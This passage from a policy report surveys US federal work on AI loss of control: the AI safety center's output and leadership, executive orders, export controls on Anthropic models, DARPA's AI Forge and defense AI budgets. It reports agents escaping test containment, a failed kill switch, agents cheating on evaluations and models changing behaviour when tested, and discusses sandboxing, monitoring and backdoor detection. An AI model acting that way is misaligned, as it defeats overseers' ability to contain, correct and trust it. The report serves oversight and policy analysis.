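The Center does not classify its work by type of risk, so any estimate depends on sorting its publications by subject. In late 2026, NIST's public pages listed ten suitable items from the Center or from the NIST report series that includes its guidance. This count excludes agreements, joint work with foreign institutes and the cybersecurity staff's workshop.

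Two of the ten deal directly with agents that escape their operators' control: the October practices and a post on the Center's research blog about agents that cheat on evaluations. Three more have a different main purpose but could help prevent loss of control: the January request for comment on agent security, the agent standards initiative and a NIST report on monitoring AI systems after release.

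The other five have little direct connection to it. Two are the evaluations of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* is general guidance on running tests, and a companion report covers the statistics of test results. The last, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), is a draft on measuring uplift, which usually means how much better people do a task with AI than without it. Evaluators often use such studies to judge whether a model would help someone build a weapon.

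On this count, about a fifth of the published work deals directly with loss of control, and half relates to it at least indirectly. If the Center divided its spending in the same proportions, it would spend about $2 million a year on the problem, or $5 million including the indirect work. The real figure could differ a good deal, because a blog post and a months-long evaluation each count as one item, and because the Center may have tested American models for signs of evasion under its company agreements without publishing the results. Adding the 2025 DeepSeek evaluation would lower the share slightly.

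### Two directors and no permanent successor

The Center had trouble keeping a leader in 2026. In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns to lead it. Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, had studied how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, a problem closely related to loss of control.

Burns was gone within days, but accounts of how it happened differ. The Associated Press reported that the department hired and then fired him. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, cited a Washington Post report that officials had asked him to resign. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) cited unnamed sources who said that Burns was still going through the hiring process when the department chose someone else. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* attributed his departure after four days to his ties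 to Anthropic. The accounts agree that the department changed its mind quickly. The motive is less certain, though none suggests that officials objected to his research.

His replacement, Chris Fall, had served in the Energy Department during the first Trump administration. Fall resigned after about three months, and a Commerce spokesperson confirmed his resignation on July 20, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head while continuing to run NIST. Fall left as Washington was rethinking how to oversee frontier models (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*), and in the same month as the OpenAI break-in. The Center still had no permanent director when the Associated Press reported on it in November.

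### The end of public reports and the move toward the White House

The Center also stopped publishing reports on how safely particular AI systems were performing. ABC News reported that by August members of Congress were asking why. By then OpenAI, whose models the Center tests, had urged policymakers to give the Center more money and support.

The article described the Center as having stopped publishing its research, which is too broad. The Center stopped publishing results about named models, but it continued to issue guidance. It had issued the October practices three weeks before the article, and it released the draft on uplift two weeks after, with comments open until February 22, 2027. The results about named models matter most to outsiders who want to know whether a particular company's system is dangerous, because the guidance tells developers how to test but does not include test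 results.

Center officials had also recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, two former government officials with knowledge of the conversations told the Associated Press. The two spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about the Center. No published order confirms the arrangement, so its terms are unclear, including whether the White House can review findings before the Center releases them.

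Critics fear that officials close to the President could alter or bury findings that embarrass the AI industry. The lack of published test results makes that fear reasonable but does not show why the reports stopped. They had stopped by August, and the article described the request to report to the White House only as recent, so the new arrangement may have come afterward. The Center also had limited independence to lose, since it answers to a commerce secretary whom the President can fire. Roll Call reported that the House science committee's June bill would rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The bill would protect the Center's existence better than its freedom to publish.

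Others think a direct line to the White House could bring the Center more prominence and perhaps more money. More prominence is plausible, since an office with an acting director and a small staff has little influence of its own in Washington. A direct line might also help the Center get cooperation from companies that want to stay on good terms with the President. More money is less likely, since Congress has not yet acted on the increase the administration has already requested.

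## Presidential orders on testing frontier models

Since 2023 the White House and the Commerce Department have taken seven notable steps on frontier models, the most capable general AI models of their day. Only President Biden's October 2023 order required companies to report test results relevant to loss of control, and President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. Trump's measures have mostly concerned hacking. Only one of them, a June 2026 export control, forced a company to act. It kept Anthropic's two newest models from most users for almost three weeks.

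None of the seven came with money, so the agencies had to pay for any testing from the budgets they already had.

| Measure | Legal force | Danger covered | Money attached | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's order on AI, October 2023 (reporting duty) | Required developers to report | Weapons, hacking, models that copy themselves | None | Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
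| Biden's memorandum on AI and national security, October 2024 | Binds agencies; companies may refuse | Hacking, weapons, autonomous malicious behavior, AI that builds dangerous AI | None | Unclear since a review that Trump ordered in January 2025 |
| Trump's order on AI and cybersecurity, June 2, 2026 | Binds agencies; companies may refuse | Hacking | None | In force, but the framework for companies is secret |
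| Export controls on two Anthropic models, June 12, 2026 | Bound Anthropic | Misuse by foreign military intelligence | None | Commerce lifted them on June 30 and can reimpose them |
| Order on the term "super intelligence", September 29, 2026 | Binds agencies in their choice of words | None | None | In force |
| Companies' accord, September 29, 2026 | None | Models that behave or hack in unintended ways | None | Five companies and Elon Musk signed it |
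| Super Intelligence Force, October 4, 2026 | None | None in particular | None | Four officials lead it |

### The 2023 reporting duty

Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on October 30, 2023, required companies to tell the Commerce Department if they were developing, or intended to develop, a "dual-use foundation model", meaning a powerful general model that could seriously threaten security or public health. Until the department set other conditions, the requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (single arithmetic steps), or more than 10^23 if the model was trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. A company can count these operations before anyone knows what the model will be able to do. A data center with 20,000 chips, each sustaining 10^15 operations a second, would need about 58 days to reach 10^26.

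Companies had to describe their training plans, the security around them, and who held the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). They also had to report the results of their red-team tests. Until NIST wrote guidance on such testing, the reports had to include any tests of "the possibility for self-replication or propagation", as well as tests on biological weapons and on finding software flaws. The self-replication requirement dealt directly with loss of control, because a model that can copy itself onto other computers is hard to switch off.

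Biden's order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry for national defense. Companies had to report their test results but decided which tests to run, so a developer that had never tested for self-replication had nothing to report about it. The government also gained no power to delay a model that did badly.

The Commerce Department began using the power in early 2024 and in September proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly, but it had not finished the rule when Biden left office. Because such reports are confidential by law, outsiders cannot tell what officials learned from them. Trump's revocation of Biden's order ended the duty to report. On January 23, 2025, he ordered his advisers to review everything agencies had done under it and to undo whatever hindered American dominance in AI.

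### The 2024 memorandum and its tests

That review covered the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which Biden had signed on October 24, 2024, to carry out section 4.8 of the 2023 order (Center for Health Security, 2024). The memorandum directed several agencies to test frontier models, each for different dangers, but it could not require companies to submit them.

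Biden assigned the unclassified tests to the Center and made it the government's main point of contact with AI developers. The Center was to pursue voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their release, within 180 days and if companies cooperated. The deadline was April 22, 2025, according to JD Supra's *President Biden Signs First National Security Memorandum Focused on AI*. Because the Center only had to "pursue" the tests, it could comply without completing any.

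Fenwick's *White House Issues Memorandum* lists the dangers that the president's memorandum told a federal office to test for, under a deadline. Two are familiar kinds of misuse, helping with cyberattacks and speeding up the development of biological or chemical weapons. The other two are closer to loss of control. One is a model's capability to "autonomously carry out malicious behavior", which could mean doing harm with nobody directing it, although a criminal might also have started it. The other is its capability to automate the development and deployment of other models with the same dangerous abilities. If AI can build dangerous AI without much human help, people have fewer chances to notice and intervene.

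The Center roughly met the minimum by testing Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, but most of that work was already under way. Its agreements with the two developers predated the memorandum, as FedScoop noted, and Anthropic released the upgraded Claude two days before Biden signed. The published results for Claude touched on the danger of AI building AI but included little about autonomous malicious behavior.

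The Center also had 180 days to issue guidance for developers on testing and managing risks. It published a draft in January 2025, but the draft covered the misuse of models, so even full compliance with this provision would have done little about loss of control.

The classified tests went to two other agencies. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and protects government networks, had 120 days to develop a rapid, classified way to test how far a model could assist cyberattacks. The Energy Department had the same 120 days to begin testing for nuclear and radiological dangers through its National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's nuclear weapons. The NNSA had already been testing one of Anthropic's Claude models in a top-secret setting since April 2024. The NSA's progress is harder to trace because its results are secret.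 Neither agency's assignment included autonomy, so the Center was the only tester responsible for it.

The 120-day deadlines passed in February 2025, a month into Trump's term. Revoking the 2023 order did not cancel the memorandum, a separate document, but its formal status is unclear because the outcome of the January review is not public. Part of the memorandum survived in practice. The Center's June 2025 list of duties kept its role as industry's main contact and as the lead on unclassified national security tests, but no longer named autonomous behavior as a danger.

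### The June 2026 order

Trump returned to frontier model testing after Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its Mythos model had exceptional hacking ability. On June 2, he signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Most of the order concerns defending computer systems, but Section 3 gave officials 60 days to set up a classified test of models' hacking abilities and a voluntary framework for companies.

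The NSA's director uses that test to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask the government about a model while still building it. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", organizations that receive it early to strengthen their defenses. The government helps choose those partners. If a company plans to give a covered model to banks and utilities on September 30, government testers could have it from August 31, and the public might get it weeks after the banks.

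The 30 days are a maximum, so a company that offered two days would still be within the framework. Section 3(c) bars interpreting Section 3 as authority for a mandatory license or permit. The order does not specify what happens if the testers find something alarming. The Treasury, Defense and Homeland Security departments lead the work, while the Commerce Department has only a consulting role, through NIST's director. The order does not mention the Center, the only civilian office with two years' experience testing unreleased models.

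According to commentary in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, Trump had declined to sign a nearly identical draft of the order because he thought it too regulatory, and the main change before he signed was cutting the review period from 90 days to 30. The commentator opposed the order but called it a fairly major win for those in the administration who worry about safety.

The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, called the government benchmark a sturdier foundation for reviewing models than Biden's 2023 order. This is persuasive for hacking, because computing power is a rough stand-in for ability and a direct test will catch a small model that hacks well. Biden's order was better on loss of control, since it at least required companies to report on self-replication.

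The NSA's test may still incidentally detect one ingredient of loss of control, the hacking skill a model needs to break out of a secured computer system, as OpenAI's models did in July. But the test measures what a model can do when asked, and the July case depended on what the models did without being asked. The framework would not cover a model with modest hacking skill, even if it had a strong tendency to deceive its overseers.

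Officials finished the framework in early August, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), but did not publish it. On September 9 Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and others wrote to Trump and asked him to release it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what was still unknown in mid-October, including which models the framework covers and whether companies that join may still share models with foreign governments. The sharing question matters for the British institute, which tested the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 before its launch. In early November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

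### The June 12 export controls

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, a week after Trump signed the order. They share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of organizations for defensive security work. Amazon researchers then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, which led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

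On Friday, June 12, Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license before any foreign person could access either model. US export law covers technology given to a foreign citizen inside the United States as well as goods sent abroad, so the requirement applied to Anthropic's foreign employees. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, and it cut off everyone that day.

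According to Reuters (2026), which saw the letter, Lutnick said he feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. This is a fear of misuse, and the published accounts of the letter include nothing about a model acting against its operators.

Anthropic and the administration disagreed about how serious the weakness was. Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration code. It argued that withdrawing models over a narrow bypass would halt new releases across the industry if applied to everyone. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the finding, but its comparison is specific enough for others to repeat. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's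 Mythos* (2026), the administration complained that Anthropic had not responded seriously to concerns Amazon had raised.

The legal basis was also open to dispute. Lutnick relied on a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and on a regulation about items that might reach foreign military intelligence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identified two new steps in this:

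- The department appeared to treat an AI model itself as a controlled item, where earlier rules had dealt with a model's weights or source code.
- It treated remote use of a model over the internet as an export, although its own advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 had found that remote access to software was not one.

A pending bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought the department lacked it. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog also expressed doubt that the regulations fit. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, told a House committee that no other agencies had reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

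On June 26 Lutnick let approved organizations use Mythos 5 again. On June 30 he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The Center tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found both extraordinarily strong.

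*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that Anthropic accepted terms from Lutnick that required it to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for its future models. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic fell short. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to major new models, staff to work beside its testers and computing power for their research. These promises could help the study of loss of control more than the restrictions did, because government testers with early access and enough computing power can look for more than hacking, though the agencies will decide whether they do.

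### Whether the voluntary system is voluntary

Trump's June order affected OpenAI within two weeks. On June 26, at the government's request, the company released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of launching it openly as planned. The administration cleared a broad launch on July 8. The left-leaning Center for American Progress concluded that the government now in effect runs a licensing system. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached the same conclusion. The foundation had predicted such a system when Trump signed the order.

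A company that has watched a competitor lose its main product overnight will think hard before refusing a government request, but the government's legal power to compel review is less certain. Just Security noted that the June order cites no statute that would support compulsory review, and expected courts to strike down any attempt to impose it. Export law gave the administration another option, though courts may yet block its use. The Center for American Progress also saw a risk of favoritism, because the rules for approving a model are secret and the Defense Department had been fighting Anthropic in court since February.

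A power over releases is of limited use against loss of control, because a lab can lose control of a model that no customer has ever used. The July break-in happened during a test, before the question of release arose. A license for foreign users does nothing to contain such a model, and the regulation on foreign military intelligence would also fit badly, because there may be no foreign user.

### The September accord and the Super Intelligence Force

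On September 29, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which tells agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" where they had written "artificial intelligence". Wiley Rein's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026) explains that the order leaves existing laws, regulations, contracts and grants as they are. Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, is to propose a legal definition. Until then, the new term covers everything the old one did. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems that far surpass people at nearly all mental tasks, but a federal document on SI may concern ordinary AI, such as a spam filter. The order requires no testing and places no duty on any company.

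The same day, after meeting Trump, technology executives signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. It followed a series of incidents in which companies' AI agents acted outside their limits. TechSpot had also reported that OpenAI paused training of its most powerful models after one escaped containment and its kill switch failed. The signatories agreed to keep internal controls that make their technology behave as intended, to fix problems promptly, and to have outside auditors check those controls. The auditors would also check that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026).

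The accord comes closest of all Trump's measures on frontier models to addressing loss of control, but it has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding". It has no penalties or timetable, the companies appear free to choose their own auditors, and nothing obliges them to publish the findings. Trump promised a board to oversee AI safety but did not say who would sit on it. Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk signed. Microsoft and Amazon attended but declined to sign, as Stan (2026) reported in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can treat a broken public promise as deceiving consumers, but a case based on such a general one-page text would be hard to make.

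On October 4 Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force. Its leaders are Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, and their job is to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure, consumers, public interest groups and religious organizations. The Force had no budget or legal authority when Trump announced it, so it could not order a company to submit a model or an agency to test one.

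Ferguson has more power in his other job at the FTC, which, unlike the Force, can legally compel companies to produce documents. The FTC is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, over agents that escaped their testing environments. Stan reported in early October that the FTC's formal demands were expected within weeks.

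## Federal research on interpretability and control

The executives who signed the September accord promised to keep their AI systems behaving as intended, but nobody yet has a reliable method for doing this. The government funds some of the research that could produce one. Its main effort, the AI Forge program, took its first applications in August 2026 and will probably award $7.5 million to $15 million a year, about what the Center receives. Agencies have also funded older research on explaining AI systems and protecting them from attack, mostly for reasons unrelated to loss of control.

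Interpretability research studies how a model arrives at its outputs. If its methods worked well, developers could look for a hidden aim directly instead of inferring it from the model's behavior.

Control research is the study of how to keep a model from doing harm even if it is untrustworthy. A company might limit what the model can access, have a second system check its actions, and require a person to approve the risky ones.

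Robustness is a system's ability to keep working properly in unusual conditions or when someone tries to trick it. It mainly guards against human attackers, but a monitor that a person can fool with a few odd words is also a weak defense against a clever model.

### Three recommendations without a budget

The White House put all three subjects in one section of the White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, the policy document it published in July 2025. Its stated reason was military. Developers "often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output", the White House wrote in a passage quoted by Breaking Defense, and this makes advanced AI hard to use "where lives are at stake". The section has three recommendations:

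- The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the Pentagon, should lead a program on interpretability, control and robustness with the Center and the National Science Foundation (NSF).
- The government should give the three subjects priority in its next National AI R&D Strategic Plan, the document that sets goals for federal AI research.
- The Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the Center, the NSF and academic partners should organize a hackathon in which academics test AI systems for transparency, effectiveness and security weaknesses.

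The White House set no funding amount or deadline for any of the three recommendations, and an agency could have carried them all out with a few million dollars from its existing budget. *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan*, by Americans for Responsible Innovation, described the section as a call for "major investment". That overstates it, although the section's title does begin with the word "Invest".

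The section contains three of the plan's recommended actions, or about 3% of the total, which the White House put at more than 90. The three are the bullet points under the section's "Recommended Policy Actions" heading. This share gives only a rough idea of priorities, since a hackathon and a new power line each count as one action. Adding the plan's sections on evaluating AI models would raise the share, but those sections are mostly about measuring performance and finding threats such as cyberattacks.

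### AI Forge

DARPA carried out the first recommendation. In January 2026 it held a workshop where eight leading AI companies and the AI chiefs of more than fifteen defense and intelligence agencies agreed on a list of research problems. DARPA published the list on June 1, ten months after the Action Plan, with the NSF and the Center as partners.

DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) defines control as techniques for building AI systems that "reliably execute human intent". This definition is broader than the usual one in research because it covers making a model dependable as well as containing one that is not. But three of the five control problems *AI Forge* lists deal directly with loss of control.

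One of DARPA's research goals is to build secure sandboxes, closed environments that limit what an agent can do. DARPA told researchers to assume that the agent inside may be untrustworthy, either because it learned goals that differ from its operators' or because long tasks bring out behavior that nobody predicted. Its example is an automated scientist that shows "rogue behavior". Checking every action in advance would slow an agent down too much, so DARPA suggested requiring approval only for high-stakes actions and reviewing the others afterward or by sampling. Only weeks after DARPA gave this guidance, OpenAI disclosed the July break-in.

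A second aim is to correct an agent while it is working. A control system might take away one of the agent's tools, override its instructions, alter its internal processing or pause it. The third is to train models that recognize the limits of their own competence and stop to ask a person when the stakes are high. DARPA also wants better tests, because capable agents can work out that they are being tested and change their behavior.

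AI Forge addresses AI systems with the wrong goals more explicitly than anything in the Center's list of duties, but its military purpose limits it. DARPA wants containment "without degrading mission effectiveness", although it concedes that some trade-off is unavoidable. A researcher concerned only with loss of control would sometimes accept a much slower or less capable system in exchange for more certainty, but a team competing for this money has less reason to propose one. DARPA also expects the research to speed up the adoption of AI by industry and federal agencies, so AI Forge is both a caution measure and acceleration spending.

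The awards are modest. In DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), a notice to universities, the agency described projects of $750,000 to $3 million or more, lasting up to a year, with "several" awards annually. The first round had a cap of $1.5 million per project, according to GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, a page from the company that runs the program's website. DARPA has not published a total budget on its program page. If "several" means five to ten, then:

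- 5 projects × $1.5 million = $7.5 million a year
- 10 projects × $1.5 million = $15 million a year

Splitting this evenly among the three subjects would give control research $2.5 million to $5 million. The Center spends $2 million to $5 million on work related to loss of control, as estimated earlier from its publications, so AI Forge could roughly double the federal effort. The true cost would be higher because researchers get computing power and access to models on top of the $1.5 million, and it could rise further if later rounds allow larger projects.

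Applications for the first round closed on August 24, according to the listing site Granted AI. Two days later the program's website listed 129 participating institutions and no active projects. DARPA does not appear to have announced any winners since. Projects run for 12 months, so even a team that started in October 2026 would finish more than two years after the Action Plan.

The eligibility rules also limit who can take part. Each university may submit only one proposal per round, which constrains those with several strong groups, such as Berkeley and MIT. Only universities and military academies can lead a project, so Redwood Research, the nonprofit that did much to establish control as a research subject, could take part only as a partner. National laboratories cannot take part at all. These rules make the program easier to manage and spread the money around the country, but they exclude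 some of the people with the most experience.

The second round's agenda is closer to loss of control. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* lists nine problems, three of them on control, including how to control AI systems that carry out research and experiments on their own. DARPA had added a fourth subject, AI assurance, which is about justifying continued trust in a system as conditions change. The schedule for this round was due on October 23, but in late November the website still had the notice promising it.

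### The strategic plan and the hackathon

The other two recommendations have had far fewer visible results. The White House asked for public comments on a new strategic plan in spring 2025, before it published the Action Plan, but there is no public sign of a finished version. The last edition, from 2023, already had the safety and security of AI systems as one of its nine strategies, so giving these subjects priority would not have been new. They would also have competed with research on new AI paradigms, which aims to make AI more capable. CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI*, a summary from a Georgetown University research center, notes that the White House promised this research a place in the new strategic plan.

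There is no public sign of the hackathon either. The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing paper for a July hearing with the President's science adviser, covers the Action Plan and the work of his office but mentions neither project. Agencies may have held a smaller or classified event under another name. If so, outside researchers still lack the public test results that an open hackathon could have produced.

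### The National Science Foundation

The NSF is the main federal funder of computer science at universities, so most academic work on interpretability would normally depend on it. Its clearest response to the Action Plan is AI Forge. The NSF does not appear to have opened a separate call on the three subjects since the plan came out, but researchers can still apply through its general AI programs.

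The administration requested $655.2 million for AI research at the NSF in fiscal 2027, according to the House Science Committee. That is about one-sixth of the agency's total request and less than the agency planned to spend on AI in 2025. The figure covers all AI research, including work to make models more capable, and the committee's paper does not list interpretability, control or robustness separately. If those subjects received 2% of the money, they would get about $13 million, as much as AI Forge might provide; at 5%, they would get about $33 million. These amounts are illustrations rather than estimates, but they show that ordinary NSF grants could easily matter more than the program the White House asked for.

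The administration also requested a 54.7% cut to the NSF's total budget, from $8.75 billion to $3.96 billion. The NSF expected to fund 7% of competitive proposals under this budget, down from 18%. A professor with a good idea for detecting deception in models would then be much less likely to get NSF funding, regardless of what the White House had recommended on the subject.

Raj Korpan made a similar argument in Brookings' *What to make of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan*, writing that the administration was "gutting" the NSF, which it had asked to carry out much of the plan. That is a fair description of what the administration requested, but Congress cut the NSF's appropriation by only about 3% in fiscal 2026, from $9.06 billion to $8.75 billion, and has not settled the 2027 figure. Later events better support Korpan's complaint that the administration had destabilized the agency.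 In April 2026 Trump dismissed all 22 members of the board that oversees it, and by July he had not replaced them.

### Older programs and their motives

A count that starts with the Action Plan would understate federal research on these subjects. DARPA and its counterpart for the intelligence agencies, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), were working on related problems years before officials talked much about loss of control.

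| Program | Agency and starting year | Problem it addresses | Money on public record | Likely without concern about loss of control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explainable AI | DARPA, 2017 | Users cannot tell when to trust an AI system | Nearly $8 million for one team | Yes |
| GARD | DARPA, 2019 | Attackers trick AI with altered inputs | $3.1 million for one grant | Yes |
| TrojAI | IARPA, 2019 | Attackers plant backdoors in models | None | Yes |
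| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | NSF, 2023 | AI systems behave unsafely in unexpected conditions | $20 million planned | Probably not in the same form |
| SABER | DARPA, 2025 | Enemies attack AI already in military use | $3.9 million for one contract | Yes |
| AI Forge | DARPA and NSF, 2026 | Military users cannot understand, control or protect advanced AI | Up to $1.5 million per project in the first round | Probably, with less on control |

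*Team investigates artificial intelligence, machine learning in DARPA project* (Daigle, 2017) reported the four-year contract of only one of the several teams funded by the Explainable AI program, so the whole program probably cost tens of millions of dollars. DARPA wanted AI systems that could explain their reasons to a human user and describe their own strengths and weaknesses. This goal overlaps with interpretability, but an explanation that satisfies a soldier may not describe the real cause of what the system did. DARPA warned in its 2026 list of problems that automated explanations can be fluent but false. A model that was hiding something could produce such an explanation.

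DARPA's GARD program (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception) grew out of concern that attackers could deceive AI systems. DARPA (2019) gave the example of a self-driving car that mistook an altered stop sign for a 45 mph speed limit sign. One GARD grant, to the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, grew from $174,000 to about $3.1 million by the time it ended in February 2024, according to the contract database HigherGov. The next month, DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reported that DARPA had handed the resulting tools to the Pentagon's AI office. Few of the other programs have such a clear record of producing something another agency took up.

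SABER continues this work by testing AI systems the military already uses. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported that the $3.9 million went to BAE Systems. Another DARPA program, CLARA, combines machine learning with formal reasoning so that people can check how a system reached its conclusions. Each project can receive at most $2 million, including any money the research team contributes, according to DARPA's *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)*.

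IARPA does not publish its program budgets, so TrojAI adds an unknown amount to federal spending on this research. It may be the most relevant of the older programs, since methods for finding backdoors could help find a model that conceals an aim. Researchers can also plant backdoors to test their detection methods on known cases, which they can rarely do with hidden aims that arise on their own.

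Safe Learning-Enabled Systems is the exception among the older programs. The NSF ran it with Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that had funded work on catastrophic risks from AI for years, and announced its first awards, worth $10.9 million, in October 2023. Without Open Philanthropy, the NSF would still have funded research on reliable AI, as it had for a long time, but probably not a dedicated program on these terms.

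The public figures for individual awards from DARPA's Explainable AI, GARD and SABER programs, plus the NSF's first set of awards, add up to about $26 million over nine years. The true total is much higher, because each DARPA figure covers only one team. But including all of the more than $2 billion for DARPA's *AI Next*, a 2018 campaign of some 50 new and existing programs, would overstate the total. The campaign's aims included explainability and robustness, but also automating security clearances and inventing the next generation of AI algorithms, and most of its money belongs with acceleration spending.

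AI Forge is the hardest program to classify. The Pentagon would want AI that its users can understand and that enemies cannot trick even if loss of control were not a concern, and DARPA had been funding research on making AI understandable since 2017 and on making it hard to trick since 2019. But the program's problems about agents with goals of their own draw on ideas from researchers worried about loss of control, and the older DARPA programs in the table had no equivalent.

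## Defense money for AI

The Pentagon, which funds AI Forge through DARPA, asked Congress for $112.5 billion for AI and autonomous systems in fiscal 2027. About three-quarters of that depends on a separate law that the Pentagon assumed Congress would pass, and more than half of the rest is for drones and other unmanned systems. Four Pentagon agreements with companies that build frontier models have a combined ceiling of $800 million, but public records list awards of about $8 million, less than the Center gets in a year.

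| Fiscal year | Amount | What it covers | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 and 2025 | No combined figure | The Pentagon did not yet treat autonomy as a budget category | None |
| 2025 and 2026 | $153.3 billion | All military purposes, including some AI and drones | Provided by the 2025 reconciliation law |
| 2026 | $13.4 billion | Drones, other unmanned vehicles and their software | Request |
| 2027 | $58.5 billion | AI and a joint command network | Request; $46.0 billion needs a further law |
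| 2027 | $54.0 billion | Autonomous and remotely operated systems | Request; $39.2 billion needs a further law |
| 2027 | $20.6 billion | Defenses against drones | Request; $14.4 billion needs a further law |

The Pentagon first listed autonomy as a separate category in its fiscal 2026 budget request, according to Defense Daily's *DoD Says Budget Request Includes $13 Billion For Autonomy And Related Systems*. Contracts are a better guide to spending in the two years before that. *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) counts 1,743 federal contracts from September 2023 to March 2026 whose descriptions mention AI. Agencies had obligated $7.2 billion on these contracts, out of a potential value of $91.8 billion. Defense Department contracts accounted for $90.7 billion of that potential value.

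The previous batch of contracts, from January 2022 to September 2023, had $675 million in obligations, so the total grew almost elevenfold. But the new batch covers about 30 months and the old one about 20, so obligations per month grew closer to sevenfold. A keyword search counts the full value of a contract even if AI plays a minor part in it, and it misses AI work described in other words.

### What the $13.4 billion for 2026 would buy

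The Pentagon divided its fiscal 2026 request for autonomy into five parts:

- $9.4 billion for aerial drones
- $1.7 billion for unmanned vessels on the surface
- $734 million for underwater systems
- $210 million for ground vehicles
- $1.2 billion for software and for making the different systems work together

Vehicles account for about $12.0 billion of this, or 90%. Some of that money is for remotely operated vehicles rather than autonomous ones.

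CDO Magazine (2025) described the whole $13.4 billion as an investment in AI and autonomy. It also listed $200 million for "AI and automation technologies". The five parts above add up to $13.2 billion, so the $200 million is probably part of the total. If so, about 1.5% of the best-known figure for Pentagon AI spending was specifically labeled AI.

The request is also hard to track through Congress. *Pentagon spreads autonomy funding across 348 budget lines in FY-26 request* (Sherman, 2025) traced the money to hundreds of separate programs. Congress decides funding by account and program, not by theme, such as autonomy, so no appropriation neatly matches the $13.4 billion.

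### The 2025 reconciliation law

In 2025, Congress added defense money outside the annual appropriations bills through reconciliation, a procedure that lets budget bills pass the Senate by a simple majority. The Department of War, as the administration has called the Defense Department since September 2025, planned to allocate $153.3 billion from the resulting law, Public Law 119-21, nearly all in fiscal 2026, according to its *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026).

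That sum covers every military purpose, and the AI share has to be pieced together from individual programs, such as underwater drones. Defense One (2025) reported that the Pentagon requested $4.8 million for small and medium undersea vehicles in its regular 2026 budget and planned another $137.2 million from reconciliation. The program had $88 million in 2024 and $53 million in 2025. Its funding would have fallen by 91% in 2026 without the reconciliation law, but instead it more than doubled. Funding for large undersea vehicles rose from $6.9 million in 2025 to $185 million because of reconciliation.

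Some of the $13.4 billion request therefore probably relied on reconciliation money, so adding the two figures would count that money twice. Reconciliation money runs out, which leaves a gap in later budgets. For fiscal 2027, the Pentagon planned to fill that gap with a second reconciliation law.

### The 2027 request

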